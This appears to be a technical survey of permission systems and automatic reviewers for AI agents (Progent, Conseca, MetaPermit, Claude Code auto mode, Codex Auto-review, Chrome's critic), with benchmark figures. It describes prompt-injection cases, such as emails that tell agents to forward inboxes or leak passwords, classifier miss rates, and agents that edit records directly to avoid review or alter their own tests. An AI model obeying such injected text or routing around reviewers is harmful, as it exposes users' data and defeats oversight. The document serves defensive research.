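SP 800-207 keeps control traffic (the messages between the engine, the administrator and the enforcement points) logically separate from the data traffic of ordinary applications. Ordinary devices shouldn't have direct access to control traffic. For an agent, web pages, project files and the agent's own messages would count as data, and nothing in them could directly change a rule. But the controller may still read that data before deciding.

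SP 800-207 also warns that someone might subvert the decision process. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-207* summarizes this threat as improperly accessing or manipulating the configuration of the policy engine and policy administrator. An agent that edits its own settings file fits this description, but one that supplies a misleading test result doesn't, because it leaves the configuration intact.

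### When identity is not in doubt

Login systems try to establish who someone is. An agent's identity may already be certain, because the software that started it can identify which agent is running, on which computer and with whose credentials. Every signal a login system checks could match while the agent deletes the wrong folder. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit with people. Their protections aren't meant to stop users who deliberately share their credentials, and few technical controls can detect such sharing.

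An agent's history is also less informative than a person's. At Telenor, people who logged in less than once a month faced extra login checks far more often than daily users, partly because their devices and network addresses had more time to change. An agent may get a completely different task every hour, so unusual behaviour is often legitimate. Familiar behaviour isn't necessarily safe either, because pushing code to a server may be routine on one project and forbidden on the next.

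Bank fraud is a closer comparison. In many scams, the real account holder makes the payment after a criminal has deceived them, so checking identity doesn't help. The Federal Reserve's guidance on payments security suggests looking at the transaction and its circumstances. A bank can check whether the payment is unusually large, whether it goes to a new account, and whether the customer is on a phone call while using the banking app. It can then delay the payment and warn the customer. An agent that follows instructions in a hostile email is in much the same position as the deceived customer, but warning the agent might not help because it may still treat the instructions as genuine, so the warning has to go to the user.

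The likelihood ratio remains useful once the question changes. Suppose a controller lets an agent deploy a fix after the tests pass, and wants to know whether the fix is faulty. The relevant ratio is

$$\frac{p(\text{tests pass} \mid \text{faulty fix})}{p(\text{tests pass} \mid \text{sound fix})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a sound fix passes its tests 98% of the time. If the agent wrote the tests, a faulty fix might pass 95% of the time. The ratio of the faulty pass rate to the sound one is then about 0.97, so a pass barely changes the odds of a fault. If someone else maintains the tests and a faulty fix passes only 10% of the time, the ratio is about 0.10, and a pass cuts those odds by roughly nine tenths. Even then, a pass shows only that the fix probably works, not whether the user wanted the agent to deploy it.

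Freeman and colleagues point out that a login challenge designed to detect bots, such as a puzzle, does nothing against a human attacker, while a code sent by phone or email works because the attacker must also gain access to the phone or mailbox. An agent can answer almost any question about its own reasons, and one that manages the user's inbox could read an emailed code. A challenge to an agent's request therefore has to go through a channel that its tools can't reach, such as a prompt on a separate device that only the user can answer.

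## Can a permission policy follow the task without being rewritten by it?

A prompt on a separate device works for an occasional decision, but an agent's needs can change at every step. Systems that adapt permissions therefore usually have software write the policy, and that software must determine what the task requires. Much of that information comes from messages, files and web pages that the agent reads during the task, and some of it may be hostile.

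### Two requests through one channel

The email example from Shi and colleagues shows the difficulty step by step. Progent, their permission system, starts with a policy that allows only a search for the email whose tasks the user wants done. What the agent reads next can change the policy:

| What the agent does | What it reads | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the email | A to-do list that asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack | Expansion: read recent emails, look up the user's Slack account, post on Slack |
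| Looks up the Slack account | The user's handle, alice | Narrowing: post only to alice |
| Reads the 20 most recent emails | Among them, an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | No change, if the system works |

No blanket rule works here. If the controller rejected every request for a new tool, the agent could never post the summary. If it accepted them all, the agent would forward the inbox and still post the summary, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

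### Writing the policy before the agent reads anything

One approach is to keep untrusted text away from the policy writer. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a prototype that writes a new policy for each task before the agent starts work. Its policy generator, a language model, receives the user's request, the tool documentation and any other context the developer has classed as trusted, but not the contents of emails or files. It produces constraints on each tool and briefly explains each constraint so that a person can check it.

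In an example from Tsai and Bagdasarian, Alice asks the agent to find her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The generator lets the agent send email, but only from Alice, only to addresses at work.com and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting email because the task doesn't involve deletion.

From then on, an ordinary program enforces the policy without using a model. It compares each command with the constraints and either runs the command or returns the explanation to the agent, which can try something else. A hostile email can still mislead the agent, but it can't change the policy, because the generator wrote the policy before the agent opened the email.

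The policy then depends on what the developer trusts. With a trusted list of email addresses, the generator can limit messages to one team when it might otherwise have to allow the whole company. But Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an email address is long enough to contain an instruction, so an attacker could use even this list to influence the policy. Their prototype also trusts the names of files and folders. If an agent names a file during one task, that name becomes trusted input to the policy for the next. The agent therefore has a little influence over its own later permissions, even without an outside attacker.

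Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 file and email tasks, and averaged the results over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed (of 20) | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The agent completed two fewer tasks out of 20 with Conseca. Conseca blocked some commands that were convenient but not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the simple agent couldn't find another way to do the task.

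The evidence on security is more limited because it comes from one planted email, in which an employee asked for all messages about urgent security problems. The agent with no policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails.

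In that task, the right permissions depended on emails that the generator couldn't read. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this problem with the example of a user who asks the agent to "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". The generator has to guess which permissions the email requires. If it grants too few, the agent can't finish the work, but extra permissions leave room for an attack. The two suggest asking the user for more context, or cleaning up tool results so the generator can safely read them. Asking the user brings back the prompts that adaptive permissions are supposed to reduce, and cleaning up the results requires recognizing hostile text, which isolating the generator had made unnecessary.

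### Letting the policy shrink but not grow

Progent does let untrusted text influence the policy, but limits the direction of the change. A policy $P$ is a list of rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all tool calls that $P$ allows. After each call, the system goes through these steps:

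1. A language model decides whether the policy might need to change. It sees the user's request, the available tools and the call, but not the result, so hostile text in that result can't influence the decision.
2. If a change might be necessary, the model writes a candidate policy $P'$, this time with the result in view.
3. A solver tests whether $A(P') \subseteq A(P)$.
4. If so, $P'$ takes effect immediately. If not, $P'$ is an expansion and needs approval.

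The solver is an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula about things such as numbers and text can ever be true. Progent turns both policies into formulas. For each tool $t$, the question is whether there are any arguments $v$ that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't:

$$\exists v:\ \Phi_{P'_t}(v) \land \lnot\,\Phi_{P_t}(v)$$

Here $\Phi_{P_t}(v)$ means that $P$ allows a call to $t$ with arguments $v$. When the model restricts Slack posts to alice, the new policy allows no arguments that the old one didn't, because the old policy already allowed posts to anyone. If a hostile email tricks the model into adding the right to send email, any email is a newly allowed call, because the old policy allowed none. The solver doesn't judge whether a change is sensible, so hostile text can't persuade it.

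Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, and the proof is short. Let $P_0$ be the policy in force after the last approval. Every automatic update passes the test, so

$$A(P_0) \supseteq A(P_1) \supseteq A(P_2) \supseteq \dots$$

The agent can never make a call that $P_0$ didn't allow, however many updates follow. The proof assumes nothing about the model that writes the updates, so even if an attacker dictated every update, the agent's permissions could only shrink until the next approval.

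The guarantee covers calls, though, not their consequences. A rule that lets the agent run a project's tests allows the same call before and after the agent edits those tests, even though the edit changes what the call does. Zhang and Zhang avoid this problem by defining their ceiling as a set of effects, but someone then has to work out the effects of each call.

A narrowing can also be a mistake. Hostile text might lead the model to remove a tool that the task needs, and the agent would then have to request an expansion to restore it. Progent also cannot stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires, such as text that persuades a travel-booking agent to choose one legitimate hotel over another. Shi and colleagues excluded two such attacks from their tests.

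### What Progent's results measure

With Progent in place, only 1.0% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 39.9% without it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent.

In these runs, however, the system approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues intended this as a worst case, to represent a user who agrees to anything. But it also meant that $P'$ took effect whether or not it passed the solver's test. The headline figures therefore show that gpt-4o, the 2024 OpenAI model that wrote the policies, rarely wrote one that let an attack through, but they don't test monotonic confinement.

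Shi and colleagues compared four settings on AgentDojo:

| Setting | How Progent treats updates | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | Keeps the initial policy throughout | 2.5% |
| Approve everything | Applies every update | 1.0% |
| Deny expansions | Applies only narrowings | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Manual review | Has a person check the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from the initial policy, which the model writes from the user's request before the agent reads anything, much as in Conseca. Updating the policy helped further even when every expansion was approved, presumably because narrowing it removed permissions that some attacks needed. Denying all expansions gives the full guarantee without relying on anyone's judgement, but the agent could never finish the to-do task because the initial policy doesn't include Slack.

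Shi and colleagues based the 0% for manual review on an ideal, security-conscious reviewer who would never give the agent unrestricted use of a payment tool and would reject any expansion that added an attacker's address. The figure doesn't show how closely real users match that reviewer.

The reviewer would see few requests, since only 6% of policy updates were expansions. A long task could still produce several, because that figure is a share of updates, not tasks. Shi and colleagues had also allowed harmless read-only tools in every AgentDojo task, so the agent probably needed fewer expansions.

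They also tried three kinds of attack aimed at the policy updates. These raised the attack success rate only marginally, even when every expansion was approved. On Agent Security Bench, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Rules they wrote by hand with that knowledge stopped all of the attacks.

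The size of the improvement also depends on the agent's model. With no defence, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%.

### Fixed rules and a form for the model to fill in

A model that writes policies may write different ones for nearly identical tasks. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, make this objection to both Conseca and Progent. In their own system the rules never change, and the model only fills in a short form about each tool call:

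| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action, or only a conversation? | Action, conversation |
| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data? | High risk, low risk |
| Does the tool serve the user's goal? | Directly, as a prerequisite, in a supporting role, no |
| Does the user's request justify the call's arguments? | Yes, no |

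An ordered list of rules turns the answers into a decision, and MetaPermit refuses any call whose form is incomplete or invalid. In an example from Ma and colleagues, Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. While checking her transactions, the agent finds a note from Eve, an attacker who poses as Alice and asks for the same amount. If the agent tries to pay Eve, the model should answer that a payment tool serves Alice's goal but that her request doesn't justify this recipient. A rule then blocks the payment and returns the reason, so the agent can try again with Bob's account.

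Since nothing the agent reads can change the rules, an attack that gets one call through doesn't widen the policy for the next. An attacker also has to get a combination of favourable answers from the model. Ma and colleagues tested this with 95 malicious calls, accompanied by text that revealed the form and urged the model to give answers the rules would accept. The model lowered its risk estimate in 16.8% of the calls, but it still found a mismatch with the user's request every time, and MetaPermit blocked all 95.

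Ma and colleagues argue that outside text can't affect the answers to two questions, whether the user wants an action and how clear the goal is, because those answers depend only on the user's request. In their experiments, though, a single model filled in the whole form and could see earlier tool results. With the hostile text present, the first answer changed in two of the 95 calls and the second in one. Chance could explain so few changes, but using a separate model that received only the user's request would remove the doubt.

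With Qwen3-235B as the agent's model, MetaPermit reduced the attack success rate from 26.49% to zero across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rate fell from 2.85% to 0.08%. In the six remaining cases, the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, and the agent made no harmful call.

The cost was uneven. On AgentDojo, the share of tasks that MiniMax completed under attack fell only from 72.0% to 69.4%. AgentDyn was a different matter:

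| AgentDyn tasks | Qwen, without and with MetaPermit | MiniMax, without and with MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 45.11%, 9.33% | 31.44%, 16.67% |
| Daily life | 61.00%, 14.80% | 54.80%, 35.60% |
| GitHub | 69.11%, 19.22% | 54.45%, 29.67% |

AgentDyn deliberately includes some third-party instructions that help with the task, as the to-do list does. A rule that requires justification in the user's own request blocks Eve's account number, but it probably also blocks many addresses and amounts that the agent had good reason to get from other sources.

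Ma and colleagues also tested CaMeL, which did even worse on these tasks. It has a model plan the whole task in advance from the user's request and keeps outside data from changing the plan. With Qwen, CaMeL completed 74.04% of AgentDojo's office tasks, more than the undefended agent, but it completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with either model. Working from trusted context alone can therefore fail completely when the agent has to discover what the job is, even though it can succeed when the request specifies the job.

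MetaPermit can also reach different decisions on the same request. Its fixed rules always give the same decision for the same completed form, but the model may fill in the form differently from run to run. When Ma and colleagues ran 50 requests 20 times each, the completed form was identical across all runs for only 6% of requests. The final decision was identical for 42%, compared with 32% when the same model answered "allow" or "deny" directly. They call their guarantee "architectural rather than semantic" because the rules can't verify that the form is correct.

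### Using the request only to remove access

An organization may have good reasons to give an agent general permission to export records, even though the current user only wants a summary. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts from the organization's standing policy and uses the user's request only to remove permissions.

A gateway between the agent and its tools turns an authenticated message from the user into a short-lived certificate. The certificate lists the kinds of action the message calls for, the resources involved and limits such as amounts. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's own earlier replies can't add anything to it. If the user asks for a summary of this period's records, the gateway hides the export tool from the agent and rejects any attempt to call it.

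When the task reaches a new stage, the gateway issues a new certificate, which depends on something the user said. Suppose the user asks the agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one the user approves. The first certificate covers finding and showing the duplicates. The gateway issues a certificate for deletion only after the user has chosen a record and confirmed, and that certificate covers only that record.

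Zhu and Wang distinguish staying within the organization's policy from staying within the user's request. The gateway allows a call only if both the standing policy and the certificate permit it, so even a certificate that a model has written badly can't let through a call the policy forbids. Keeping the agent within the user's request also requires a certificate no broader than the request and a sound estimate of what each call will do, and the gateway can't guarantee either.

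In the experiments, three open-weight models wrote certificates and planned actions for 34 artificial tasks, with three attempts at each. In the 198 trials that involved an attack or an ambiguous request, the agent completed no unsafe action, but the gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts for later review. Twenty-four of these drafts went beyond the user's request, for example by specifying a larger amount, and their certificates had missing or weak limits. In a separate test, the same models identified the general kind of action for 73% to 85% of requests, but the exact resources for only 18% to 58%.

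The lack of unsafe actions isn't strong evidence for certificates, because the gateway's existing controls already held risky changes as drafts. In an earlier test with 176 scripted cases, those controls alone let no unsafe action through either.

None of the 108 trials with harmless requests finished without a review step, and only 36 produced a draft that someone could approve. Sixty-seven trials failed because the models wrote malformed tool calls, so the certificates weren't the main cause of failure.

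Zhu and Wang then recalculated the results with stricter checks on the certificates' limits. These checks would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts, but also cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang designed the checks after seeing which drafts got through, so new attacks might be harder to catch.

### Who can vouch for a new permission?

Research on information flow offers a more general way to judge these designs, by tracking who may read each piece of data and who could have influenced it. Useful programs sometimes have to release secret information on purpose, and an attacker might influence what they release. A property called robust declassification requires that an attacker who can influence a system learn no more than one who can only observe it.

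Arden, Liu and Myers apply similar reasoning to permissions in *Flow-Limited Authorization*. In their example, a company, Acme, lets its employees read its trade secrets. Bob, an employee, can name others who may act on his behalf, and he names Rival, a competitor. Because Rival can act for Bob and Bob can act as an employee, Acme's system releases the secrets to Rival. Bob had no right to release them, but he changed a fact that the system relied on, as an agent does when it edits the tests that unlock its network access.

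Arden and colleagues propose a condition called robust authorization, which requires that attackers can't influence authorization decisions. They give a computer-checked proof that their model satisfies it.

*A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) builds the condition into a small programming language. Before a program can assume that $p$ may act for $q$, written $p \geqslant q$, it needs evidence with at least the integrity of $q$'s "voice", written $\nabla(q)$. Integrity measures how much others could have influenced the evidence. The requirement also covers any information that affected how the program produced the evidence, so an attacker can't get around it by influencing an earlier step.

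For agents, this means that whatever sets a permission must be at least as trustworthy as the party whose authority the permission uses. If an agent works with the user's access, an email from a stranger can't justify widening that access.

Conseca meets this standard if the context it trusts is trustworthy. Progent meets it for expansions if a trustworthy approver decides on them, but not if the system approves them automatically. MetaPermit doesn't fully meet it. The model has untrusted text in its context when it fills in the form, so MetaPermit's safety depends on how well the model resists that text.

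The same principle suggests how to tell the to-do list from the hostile email. The user named the sender and subject of the to-do email in the original request, and so delegated some authority to its author. If the system can confirm who sent it, the list can justify a few extra permissions. The stranger's email comes through the same tool but can't justify any, because the user never mentioned it.

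Someone would still have to limit the delegation in advance, or the to-do list could justify forwarding the inbox too. As with Conflux, the system would also need accurate records of authorship.

### The case against policies written by models

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) examines Conseca and Progent as part of an attempt to give agent security the kind of definitions and proofs used in cryptography.

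They object that Conseca uses one language model to protect another, so the defence is vulnerable to the same kind of attack as the agent. They call this the "LM-to-secure-LM" paradox. Tsai and Bagdasarian reasonably answer that hostile text can only mislead a model that reads it, and their generator reads only trusted context. The objection is stronger if an attacker can get text into that context, for instance through an email address. The generator can also misunderstand a request without any attack, and Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca's guarantees depend on the quality of its policies.

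Another of their objections is harder to answer. The part of the agent that chooses actions does read untrusted text, and hostile text could lead it to combine individually harmless actions in a harmful way. Suppose a policy lets an agent read personnel files and email colleagues. The agent could then send a file to a colleague who has no right to see it, without breaking either rule. Conseca checks each action separately, so it could miss this even if the generator read the user's request correctly. A system like SEAgent, which tracks how information passes between components, is better suited to this.

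Villa and colleagues' main concern about Progent is the model that updates the policy. This model reads tool results that may be hostile, and they argue that its resistance to attack depends on how its prompts are worded. Splitting the update into two prompts helps only to the extent that an attacker has to get past both.

This is a fair description of the updating model, but the critique cites Progent under an earlier title and doesn't discuss the solver. An attacker who completely controls the updating model still can't add any permissions if Progent denies every expansion. The objection fully applies when Progent approves every expansion, as in the headline experiments, because then only the model's resistance to attack keeps a hostile email from widening the policy.

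Villa and colleagues recommend that a separate model evaluate each proposed update in isolation from the agent. They support this kind of design with a theorem about systems that must satisfy two conditions at once, such as being helpful and being harmless:

$$\phi = \phi_1 \land \phi_2$$

One component proposes outputs that should satisfy $\phi_2$, and another accepts or rejects them according to $\phi_1$. If each component works properly without an attacker and is secure for its own condition when attacked, the combined system is secure for both conditions.

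The theorem shows how to combine secure components, but not how to build one. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that no program can fully implement $\phi$, since it includes judgements about what is useful and harmless. Progent's solver could at least limit the checker's work to the small share of updates that expand the policy. But to confirm that the to-do list required Slack, the checker would have to read the emails behind the expansion, and it could then be misled by the same hostile text as the updating model.

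## Can an automatic reviewer avoid being steered by the agent it reviews?

An automatic reviewer can be manipulated by the same hostile text as the agent if it reads everything the agent reads, but it needs some of that context to tell whether the user wanted the action. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each built an automatic reviewer into a product, and the three reviewers read different material.

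### What each reviewer reads

In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory mostly go ahead without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier for review. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's prose and the tool results. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look like an attack.

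OpenAI's reviewer for Codex handles only requests to cross a boundary, such as requests to run a command outside the sandbox or reach a blocked website. *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer is itself a Codex agent with a narrower job. It gets a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the updates that the main agent showed the user, and the relevant tool calls and results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make its own read-only checks, but rarely does.

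Google's Chrome browser includes an agent, based on the Gemini model, that can click and type on web pages. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each action after the agent plans it. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, and vetoes actions that don't serve the user's stated goal.

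| Reviewer | What it reviews | Agent's prose | Tool results or web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Removed | Removed |
| Auto-review | Requests to cross a sandbox or policy boundary | Only what the user saw | Relevant results included |
| User Alignment Critic | Each action the agent plans | Only metadata about the action | No unfiltered web content |

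Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use. For each task, a gating function decides which origins (roughly, websites) are relevant. The design has one list of origins that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. Information from either list can go only to origins on the second, so a hijacked agent has few places to send stolen data. Before the agent can visit a new origin, a version of the critic must find it relevant to the task. The first release tracked only the second list.

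Adding an origin expands the agent's permissions, and the agent can only propose it. But a web page can still influence what the agent proposes. Google (2026) advises developers building similar critics to compare the user's prompt with the tool's name and arguments. The agent writes those arguments after reading the page, so they could contain text from the page. Parker says that Google measures how often test attacks succeed but gives no figures, so it's hard to judge how much this matters in Chrome.

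### Why Anthropic removes the agent's words

An agent can give a persuasive justification for a bad action. It might write that the user implicitly approved the action earlier, or that it definitely created the file it is about to delete. Anthropic removes such statements so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the short descriptions that accompany tool calls.

The agent still writes the tool calls, so the classifier's instructions tell it to judge them by what they would do rather than how they are worded. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script's contents. It should also treat a chain of commands as one action.

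Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input because hostile text usually arrives in them. Suppose a project file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent issues a command to do so. The classifier can block the command without reading the file, because the command sends passwords to an outside address and the user never asked for that.

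The disadvantage is that the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the agent may have looked up the ID or made it up. The result of the lookup would show which, but the classifier doesn't see it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to prompt injection.

The agent can sometimes supply the missing detail in the command itself. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks a command to force-delete a whole folder if the command identifies the folder by a variable whose value the classifier can't determine. The agent can then retry with the exact path. This is safer than having the classifier read the agent's explanation, because the classifier checks the same path the computer will delete.

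Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. The classifier did worse on a set of real overeager actions when it received the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to affect the decision. When the classifier received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic doesn't say how large these differences were.

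Auto-review does read some of the agent's messages and tool results. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers sometimes misled it into approving commands the user hadn't approved. The researchers don't say what misled it, so this isn't direct evidence that Anthropic's choice is better.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

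| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can overturn a block but not an approval. This makes auto mode much less disruptive but more likely to miss dangerous actions.

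The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so it leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Since Anthropic used the same set to tune the first stage and compare inputs, the classifier might do worse on new cases.

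Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a large improvement over having no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. In its later study, however, paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did.

### Seeing the danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the shared history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorize it. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as permission for the new action.

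Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. Removing the agent's prose doesn't solve the problem, because the weak evidence is in the user's own messages. Removing it might even make some of those messages harder to interpret. If the user writes "yes, do that", the classifier doesn't see what the user is agreeing to.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. The classifier judged 160 of the resulting actions. It missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, since they chose ambiguous requests on purpose. Their results show that a reviewer that works well on ordinary traffic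 can do badly when a request leaves important details to the agent.

Anthropic says that under auto mode's current rules, a user who wants to clear a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the agent can't treat it as permission for later ones.

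If a user says "wait until I review before deploying", Claude Code's classifier should block deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that the review has happened. However, the classifier checks the transcript for the restriction each time, so the restriction can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a stored deny rule for anything that must not happen.

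Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists user authorization among the problems that developers of automatic reviewers still face. A reviewer has to establish informed consent without constantly interrupting tasks that may run for hours or days.

### Actions that never reach the reviewer

An agent's choice of tool can determine whether a reviewer checks an action. In Ji and colleagues' test, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. With these edits included, auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions.

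The problem was worst in tasks like cleaning up old files and records, where auto mode missed 92.9%. The command the agents would normally have used was unavailable, so they edited the underlying records directly. They were looking for another way to finish the task, and the one they found was exempt from review, so they didn't need to evade the classifier.

Anthropic exempts project edits from the classifier's review because reviewing them would slow down routine coding, and because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control. This is reasonable for source code, but less so for a file that controls a live system. In Anderson's terms, the classifier is not always invoked, so other controls have to cover the actions it doesn't review.

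Auto-review skips even more actions. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The sandbox limits what these actions can affect, but it doesn't check whether the user wanted them. If an agent deletes the wrong file inside its workspace, the reviewer doesn't review the deletion because the agent didn't ask to cross a sandbox boundary.

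### Giving the reviewer facts about the project

Even when a reviewer does check a command, it may not be able to tell from the text alone whether the command is safe. The command `git reset --hard` can discard a day's work in one project and nothing in another. Later versions of auto mode therefore give the classifier information about the agent's working environment. Anthropic says Claude Code now checks the project's status before a destructive `git` command, and checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted.

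Giving the classifier the project's status partly reverses the decision to judge only the user's words and the agent's actions. The agent's earlier work can affect that status, and so the information the classifier receives. Claude Code reduces the risk by collecting the status itself instead of relying on the agent's report. According to Anthropic, it also reports new files to the classifier that the project's own settings would hide. The classifier also reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project instructions that the agent follows too. This input is less controlled because it can contain any text.

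Anthropic added much of this information after a two-week test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

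The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic didn't just fix the examples it received. However, Anthropic gives no sample sizes. It also added new data-handling rules along with the repository information, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't an estimate for real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything it expects Claude to do unprompted.

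Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, go further by letting the reviewer see what a command does before deciding whether to allow it. Their system, Caper, works like this:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records its effects, including changed files, attempted connections and reads of password files.
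3. It gives the reviewer a short report of those effects.
4. If the reviewer allows the command, Caper keeps the results. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

To test this, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroys a file. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They gave the same reviewer model different information:

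| What the reviewer read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

More dialogue made the reviewer more suspicious but didn't help it distinguish a dangerous tool from a safe one, whereas observing the effects did. Once the reviewer had the observed effects, it even did better without the dialogue. This probably depends on the benchmark, where the destruction was always unwanted. In other tasks the user may have asked the agent to delete the file, and the reviewer would need to see the request to know that.

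Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode's design on these tasks, and 62.7% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. But they used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result doesn't measure Anthropic's product as customers use it.

Observed effects are also imperfect evidence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious program might behave well during the trial run and cause harm later, and that the report could carry hostile text to the reviewer. Their benchmarks didn't include attackers who adapted to Caper. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the isolated workspace, so the workspace has no network access. For the coding agent with the missing package, someone would still have to decide in advance which package registry the trial run may contact.

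Auto mode handles that request more narrowly. The agent lists the hosts that a sandboxed command needs, and the classifier judges the list together with the command. Anthropic says that if the classifier approves, Claude Code allows access to those hosts for that command only. A mistaken approval could still allow a harmful download, but it wouldn't create a permanent rule.

### When one agent instructs another

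Delegation can make an agent's words look like the user's. When a main agent gives work to a sub-agent, its instructions appear in the sub-agent's conversation as a user message. A classifier that read only that conversation would conclude that the user had authorized the whole task. *Auto mode* avoids this by checking the work at three points, according to Anthropic:

- Before the sub-agent starts, the classifier reviews the task. The user's real messages are still available then, and the classifier can block the delegation.
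- While the sub-agent works, each of its actions goes through the same checks as the main agent's.
- When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report. If it finds a problem, the main agent still gets the report, but with a security warning at the top.

The last check exists because the sub-agent may have read something hostile while working. It is weaker than the first because the main agent can ignore a warning. The classifier also reviews messages between agents.

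The check before delegation is well timed, since Xu and colleagues found that when a user's limits were lost, it was usually at the first handoff. But the check looks for dangerous tasks, and an instruction that omits one of the user's limits may look harmless. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) found that the software around a model can also mislabel tool content as user instructions. A reviewer that trusts user messages therefore depends on that software to label them correctly.

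### Trying again after a refusal

When one of these reviewers blocks an action, the agent usually gets a reason and can try something else, so a false alarm often leads to only one retry. In the illustrative sample from Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review denied seven requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Retries also give the agent more chances to get a dangerous action approved. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded would be

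$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^3 \approx 0.43$$

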